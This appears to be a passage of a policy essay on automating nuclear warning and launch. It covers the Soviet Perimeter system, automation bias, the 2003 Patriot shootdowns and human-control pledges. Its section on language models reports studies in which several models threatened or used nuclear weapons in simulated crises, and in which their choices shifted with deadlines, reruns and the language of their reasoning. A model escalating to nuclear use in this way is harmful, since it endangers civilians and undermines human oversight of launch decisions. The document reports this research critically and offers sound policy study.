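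The MPs are the most important group and the hardest to interpret. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. In the model's terms, the MPs put 1 − r at about 0.39 whether Putin or a computer decided, so their answers do not support the idea that automation works by removing the chance of refusal.

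For the MPs, stating the nuclear threat openly mattered more than automating it. In the 2025 version, their average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon was 34.3 percent after a vague warning, 38.5 percent after an explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1 percent after an automated one.

The experiments are good evidence that some people find an automated threat more frightening. They are weaker evidence about the cost of human refusals. The scenario involves blackmail by an invader, not retaliation for a nuclear attack, and the version without automation does not mention officers who might disobey. (Both versions of the paper also repeat the mistaken claim that Petrov did not report his alarm.)

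Respondents were also told as fact that the automated system was switched on, which a real enemy would struggle to establish. Horowitz and colleagues compare a hidden automated system to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver does not know that control is lost. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz add that no government would share its source code to prove that its system is automated, and that if automation gives an advantage, governments have a reason to pretend they have it. They call the shifts of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest".

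Their preferred remedy is a force that can survive a first strike. That would make a country less afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, and so less tempted to automate. They also propose a treaty against automated launch, though they admit that checking compliance might be impossible.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

The Soviet Union built the best-known approximation of such a machine, Perimeter, often nicknamed the Dead Hand. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman traced it to the late 1970s, when Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitating American strike. The same fear still makes automation attractive. In war games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, players who feared a total breakdown of command often wanted to automate nuclear launch completely, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*.

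Accounts of Perimeter differ in detail but describe roughly the same sequence:

1. During a crisis, the Soviet command switched the system on. In Podvig's account, the leaders' preliminary command gave a reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
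4. If nobody ordered it to stop within a set time, which different accounts put at between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers would launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the surviving missiles.

A satellite alarm like Petrov's could not have met these conditions, because no warheads had exploded. Perimeter therefore did not depend on a sceptical officer to prevent that kind of mistake.

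There is good evidence that the rockets could relay a launch order. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The first, fired from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew toward a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. Blair pieced together the test's purpose from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. The test does not show who or what would have given the order in a war.

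### What the officers in the bunker could decide

Most accounts include people in the bunker but differ on what they could do. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, on Hoffman's website, describes three surviving duty officers in a concrete, globe-shaped bunker who would decide whether to retaliate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a magazine article by Nicholas Thompson, mentions only one man with a launch button. Blair describes a smaller human role, in which a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic.

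Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, went further. In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said that the system would launch all the remaining missiles automatically and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button." When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, he replied that the system was off and that the command would activate it only in a crisis.

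Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, so he was probably in a position to know. But the account of his interview comes from notes, not a recording, and his remark about the button may have meant merely that the missile crews had nothing to do. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, also took part in the conversation, which was held in his office. Hines and colleagues tried to interview people separately to keep them from influencing one another, but admit that they sometimes could not. Kataev's own interview the following year is therefore not fully independent support for Korobushin's account.

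Several sources say Soviet leaders considered but rejected a fully automatic version. According to Hoffman's website, they had second thoughts after the designers had drawn it up, and built the version with duty officers instead. Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s about an automatic mode that the leadership could have activated in a "threatening period" while warning the enemy that it was on. The documents show that the idea lacked support among leaders and that the system never operated that way. Horowitz and colleagues mention two former Soviet officials who said the Dead Hand was studied, and perhaps developed, but never put into service, though it is unclear whether they meant only the automatic version.

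Podvig's documents are better evidence than the interviews, so the Soviet Union probably did reject automatic launch. If so, its leaders accepted some chance that the last officers would refuse, even though they feared a surprise attack. But Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom those officers had. Their written instructions would show whether they were allowed to refuse to launch once the conditions were met, or only had to check that the conditions were real.

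### Did assured retaliation make leaders more patient?

Perimeter was secret, which seems to defeat its purpose as a deterrent. Field quotes Dr. Strangelove's complaint in Kubrick's film that the whole point of a doomsday machine is lost "if you keep it a secret". In the model, a hidden system cannot change the attacker's estimate of r.

Horowitz and colleagues offer an explanation based on reports from former Soviet officers. They suggest that Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. If the leaders trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. A general secretary who received a report of five missiles could wait for the radars, or even for the first explosion. Odom had wanted more survivable American forces for a similar reason.

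The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that Perimeter had this effect. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. He expected radar confirmation about 14 minutes before the first impact and said an order would take 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so leaders would have more than ten minutes to decide. If he was right, Soviet planners still expected to fire before any warhead landed, even with Perimeter as a backup.

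Podvig doubts that the pressure was so strong. He cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who accepted that estimate already had a reason to wait, provided that someone could transmit the order to retaliate, which Perimeter would have made possible.

The United States dealt with the same problem through advance instructions that let some commanders act without the president. Blair says these instructions existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s and applied when commanders had lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions closely resemble Perimeter's, and the American system also depended on officers who could refuse.

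Waiting for explosions does not rule out a mistaken launch. If a nuclear weapon had exploded by accident on Soviet territory during a crisis, while Perimeter was switched on and communications had failed, the sensors would have correctly detected the explosion, but it would have been mistaken for an attack. The officers in the bunker, with no radar and no way to call anyone, might then have been the only people who could stop a launch.

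## Whether human judgment still helps when machines set the pace

The officers in Perimeter's bunker would have acted at the end of an automatic process, with almost nothing to check it against. Officers in the Cold War warning centres had several minutes to think, data that did not all pass through one computer, some idea of how their equipment behaved, and enough authority to tell a superior that the display was wrong. Software that combines the sensors' readings and recommends a response could weaken any of these advantages, though good design could preserve some of them.

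### What survives when software combines the sensors

Faster software might give officers more time. Horowitz and colleagues argue that cutting the time and steps needed for a launch gives leaders longer to weigh an ambiguous warning, but also leaves fewer points at which someone could catch an accident. A government could just as easily use the minutes saved to fire sooner, so people may not get more time to decide.

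In June 1980, SAC's duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with readings directly from some of the sensors. If a system merged both into one assessment, officers would lose that independent check, though designers could easily preserve it by keeping the raw readings on a separate screen.

Petrov's understanding of his equipment would be much harder to reproduce. According to Russia Matters, he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting the warning system's software. Few officers could know a large machine-learning system that well, because even its builders often cannot explain a particular output.

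Officers would still have the formal authority to disagree. In practice, an officer who overrules a system with a good record has to give his superiors a reason, and he may have only a feeling to offer if the software does not show how it reached its result.

Podvig discusses this problem further in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. Leaders already base their decisions on information processed by computers, so a promise to keep AI out of the launch decision does not prevent it from influencing that decision. Keeping a person in the loop therefore guarantees little if nobody, even at NORAD, can explain what the display shows. Podvig doubts that AI is a wholly new kind of danger, since every technology has "some magic element" to its users. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more. He still calls it vital to keep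 people involved, but warns against overestimating what they can do.

The events of June 1980 only partly support him, because the officers judged the alarm false within minutes. But one of their clues was that the numbers made no sense, and an AI system's mistaken assessment might be coherent and well written.

### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. Horowitz and colleagues summarize flight-simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automated aids tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems the aid did not report, and they followed its advice even when their training suggested the plane might be in danger. In a warning centre, the first error could mean missing an attack and the second believing a false alarm.

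Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested deference to robots in two simulations. Participants judged, in uncertain conditions, whether targets were enemy combatants or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgments, even though the disagreement was random. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one.

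*Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, seems to point the other way. Participants faced moral dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a person. Of those advised by the robot, several rejected its authority and none reported following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people may not notice, or may not admit, that advice has swayed them. They may also distrust a computer on moral questions but trust it to read a radar. A warning officer needs advice on radar readings, so the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues match the officer's situation more closely.

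People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite research in which people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and after a mistake lost faith in the algorithm faster than in a person. How much officers defer to a warning system may therefore depend on its recent record. If so, they would be most likely to believe a false alarm from a system that had not raised one for years.

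A useful experiment has to separate deference to machines from deference to any confident adviser. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes a design that could do this. Respondents make a decision, receive high- or low-confidence advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then decide again. A control group receives no advice. The design excludes experts because their training might bias the comparison. For warning officers, though, the effect of training is one of the main things to measure, as the history of the Patriot shows.

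### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 22 March a battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules and that a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment had contributed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably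 have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry also blamed the software's criteria for recognizing such missiles, which were much looser than the known threat from Iraq justified.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the second aircraft, a US Navy F-18, was shot down. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and studied the shootdowns at the Army's request. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Electromagnetic interference then made a radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the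 F-18 where the reported missile should have been.

Horowitz and colleagues write that people kept the final decision to fire in both cases. If Hawley is right, that was only formally true of the F-18, because the officer did not realize that his order would cause the launch. The standby rule was also meant to give people more time, but it failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what the machine would do next.

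The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Patriots fired on friendly aircraft only twice, but by Hawley's count those were two of eleven engagements. When real targets are rare, mistakes can make up a large share of the shots even if the error rate is very low. Nuclear warning is the extreme case because no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so every warning of one has been false, however good the sensors were.

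Automation bias was only part of the cause. The Defense Science Board put the aircraft identification system's poor performance first among the shortfalls and said exercises had already revealed it. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and headquarters. The Patriots did their main job well, with eight successes and one probable success against the nine missiles.

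Hawley puts more weight on how the Army prepared its crews. He had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a member of the later investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills for keeping track of all aircraft "have atrophied" after twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

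The crews had mostly done what the Army had taught them. US investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case, reasoning that he could have stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight.

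The Army later began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, a sensible reform. But a general described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then quickly making sense of a situation.

### What a machine would have done in 1983

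In September 1983, a machine assessed the data, reported an attack and rated the reliability of that warning as the highest. Whether a fully automatic system would then have launched missiles depends on the rule its designers had given it. The table compares some possibilities.

| Method of judging the warning | Likely result in September 1983 | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any satellite alarm of the highest reliability | Confirms the attack | Any fault that passes all the satellite checks |
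| Require radar confirmation | Waits, then rejects the alarm | A real attack that first disables the radars |
| Dismiss fewer than ten missiles | Rejects the alarm at once | A small first strike |
| Use a learned model to weigh how plausible an attack is | Depends on its training data and assumptions | A situation unlike anything in the data |

The first three methods use fixed thresholds, and two of them would have given the right answer, so a machine could also have rejected the alarm. But somebody would have had to choose the right rule in advance, and the Soviet designers had evidently not expected sunlight reflected off clouds to pass every check.

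A learned model could weigh several clues together, much as Petrov did. It might notice that there were only five missiles, that they rose one at a time, and that the satellite was positioned where reflections were likely. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that no real data exist on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack. A model could learn from missile tests and simulated attacks, but the simulations would reflect their designers' guesses. Without better data, they think, such a model could at most report that something was unusual, and a rare reflection from a cloud is unusual too.

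The Soviet Union had already built software to judge the danger of war, a KGB program called VRYAN. Horowitz and colleagues write that it compared American and Soviet strength and was meant to show leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send it information that fitted the leadership's fears, so its assessments reinforced those fears. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them readier to trust its numbers. If designers had used VRYAN's output to estimate how plausible Petrov's warning was, the combined system might have reported an attack with more confidence than the satellite computer alone.

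There is still a good case for using AI to reduce false alarms. It could search far more data than a duty officer can, pick out misleading signals, and warn when a satellite is badly placed relative to the sun. In June 1980, even simple software could have detected that a display contradicted every sensor. Horowitz and colleagues think better warning could make leaders less afraid of a surprise attack and so less tempted to strike first.

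A simple change to the display might also help. Petrov's satellite had detected only a flash, so a screen that showed "flash" instead of "launch" would have left the interpretation to him. He would also have needed a little more time, which could matter in a real attack.

Governments with different fears will use the same technology differently. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false alarms, whereas Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. They also report that China is investing in AI partly to avoid missing one, which could mean accepting more false alarms. An enemy could also feed a machine-learning model data designed to fool it, and the model might then be wrong with high confidence.

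### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several studies in 2026 had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make decisions for countries in imaginary nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, and the action did not have to match the stated intention. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

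Both sides made nuclear threats or raised their alert levels in 95 percent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

These deadlines fixed the turn on which the game would end, which gave a losing side a reason to gamble. Unlike a missile warning, which leaves only a few minutes to decide, they did not reduce the time a model had to think. Payne also notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

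The game included random accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a choice that was already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. The accidents were the closest the game came to testing how a model handles ambiguous evidence. But the rival still saw a real action and had to guess whether it was intended, which resembles General Perroots's problem in 1983 more than Petrov's.

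In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used shorter questions and far more of them. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

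The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended an actual nuclear attack in less than 2 percent of its answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different forces and doctrines.

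The most important result for a warning centre is that the models often changed their answers between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not see this. A more consistent model is not necessarily safer, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

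*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that even the language of the prompt could change a model's advice. Nine models advised an imaginary country, Alpha, on the last round of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent described the contest to the models as an academic game, told them that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and scenario thirty times.

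When Alpha was winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of the runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When Alpha could win only by launching, the language made little difference. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead, but five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

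A further test with Claude Sonnet suggested that the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, it launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Without an instruction about which language to reason in, it launched 40 percent of the time, so the seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

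| Study | What the model decided | Did it have to judge whether a warning was false? |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | How far to escalate against a rival | No, though a rival's action might have been an accident |
| Jensen and colleagues | Which response to recommend in a described crisis | Not scored, and it could not ask for more information |
| Touchent | Whether to strike a defenceless rival | No, the prompt gave every fact as certain |

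These studies measure how readily models threaten or use nuclear weapons, not how well they distinguish a false warning from a real attack. A model that never recommended a strike might still mistakenly report with great confidence that missiles were on the way, and a president might then launch a nuclear strike in response. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same questions to human experts for comparison.

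A better test would give a model raw sensor readings from a mix of simulated attacks and faults, let it answer "uncertain", and count both missed attacks and false alarms. Testers could not simply replay the 1983 alarm, because Petrov's story is so widely available that a model might recognize it and repeat the known answer.

### What governments have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

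| Country | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | A person "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (with the United States, 2022) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) |
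| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the United States, 2024) |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |

The American, British and French promise is much broader than the Chinese one because it includes the word "informing". Read literally, the promise covers the officers and software that assess a warning as well as the person who gives the order. But the Arms Control Association reports that governments have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the main nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Russia opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

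American law is narrower than the American promise. In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. That passage covers what happens after the president has decided, so it would not prevent software from persuading a president that an attack was under way.

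The wording also resembles a rule that already applied to the Patriot. Hawley writes that for about twenty years such systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if "a warm body" was at the controls.

*Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". That seems right. Governments' promises to follow the principle rule out the fully automatic retaliation that Soviet leaders once considered, and are useful to have on record. But a government could keep its promise and still give an officer thirty seconds to approve a recommendation that he could not check.

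### A veto or more time

A simple formula shows how a veto can lose its value. Suppose that an officer who judged the evidence independently would catch a share c of the machine's false alarms, but in a share d of cases simply accepts its answer. The share of false alarms that the officer stops is:

c × (1 − d)

In this example with invented numbers, the officer's legal power stays the same but the veto's effect varies widely. Let c be the chance that an officer who doesn't defer stops a false alarm. If c is 0.9 and the officer never defers, the veto stops 90 percent of false alarms. If the officer defers 70 percent of the time, it stops 27 percent. If a short deadline or an obscure display also reduces c to 0.3, the veto stops only 9 percent.

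Better training and displays can raise c and lower d, whereas a launch posture that does not require firing on warning relies much less on either. If leaders wait for nuclear explosions before firing, they will learn that a report of missiles was false even if every officer believed it. Extra minutes also let officers telephone the people who run the sensors and find out why the software reached its result.

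Waiting requires forces and command posts that can survive an attack, and an enemy who believes that someone will still retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues argue that survivable forces would also make a government less tempted by risky automation. Such forces could therefore reduce the danger from warning software without any change to the software.

Time does not correct every kind of mistake. It would not necessarily help leaders who misread real military preparations, as Soviet leaders might have done during Able Archer, or who mistook an accidental nuclear explosion for an attack. It also does not help much if nobody uses it to look at independent evidence.

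After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. Hawley thought this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because a short-range missile could land before permission arrived. Unlike an air-defence battery, a nuclear force that can survive an attack does not have to fire before the incoming missiles land.
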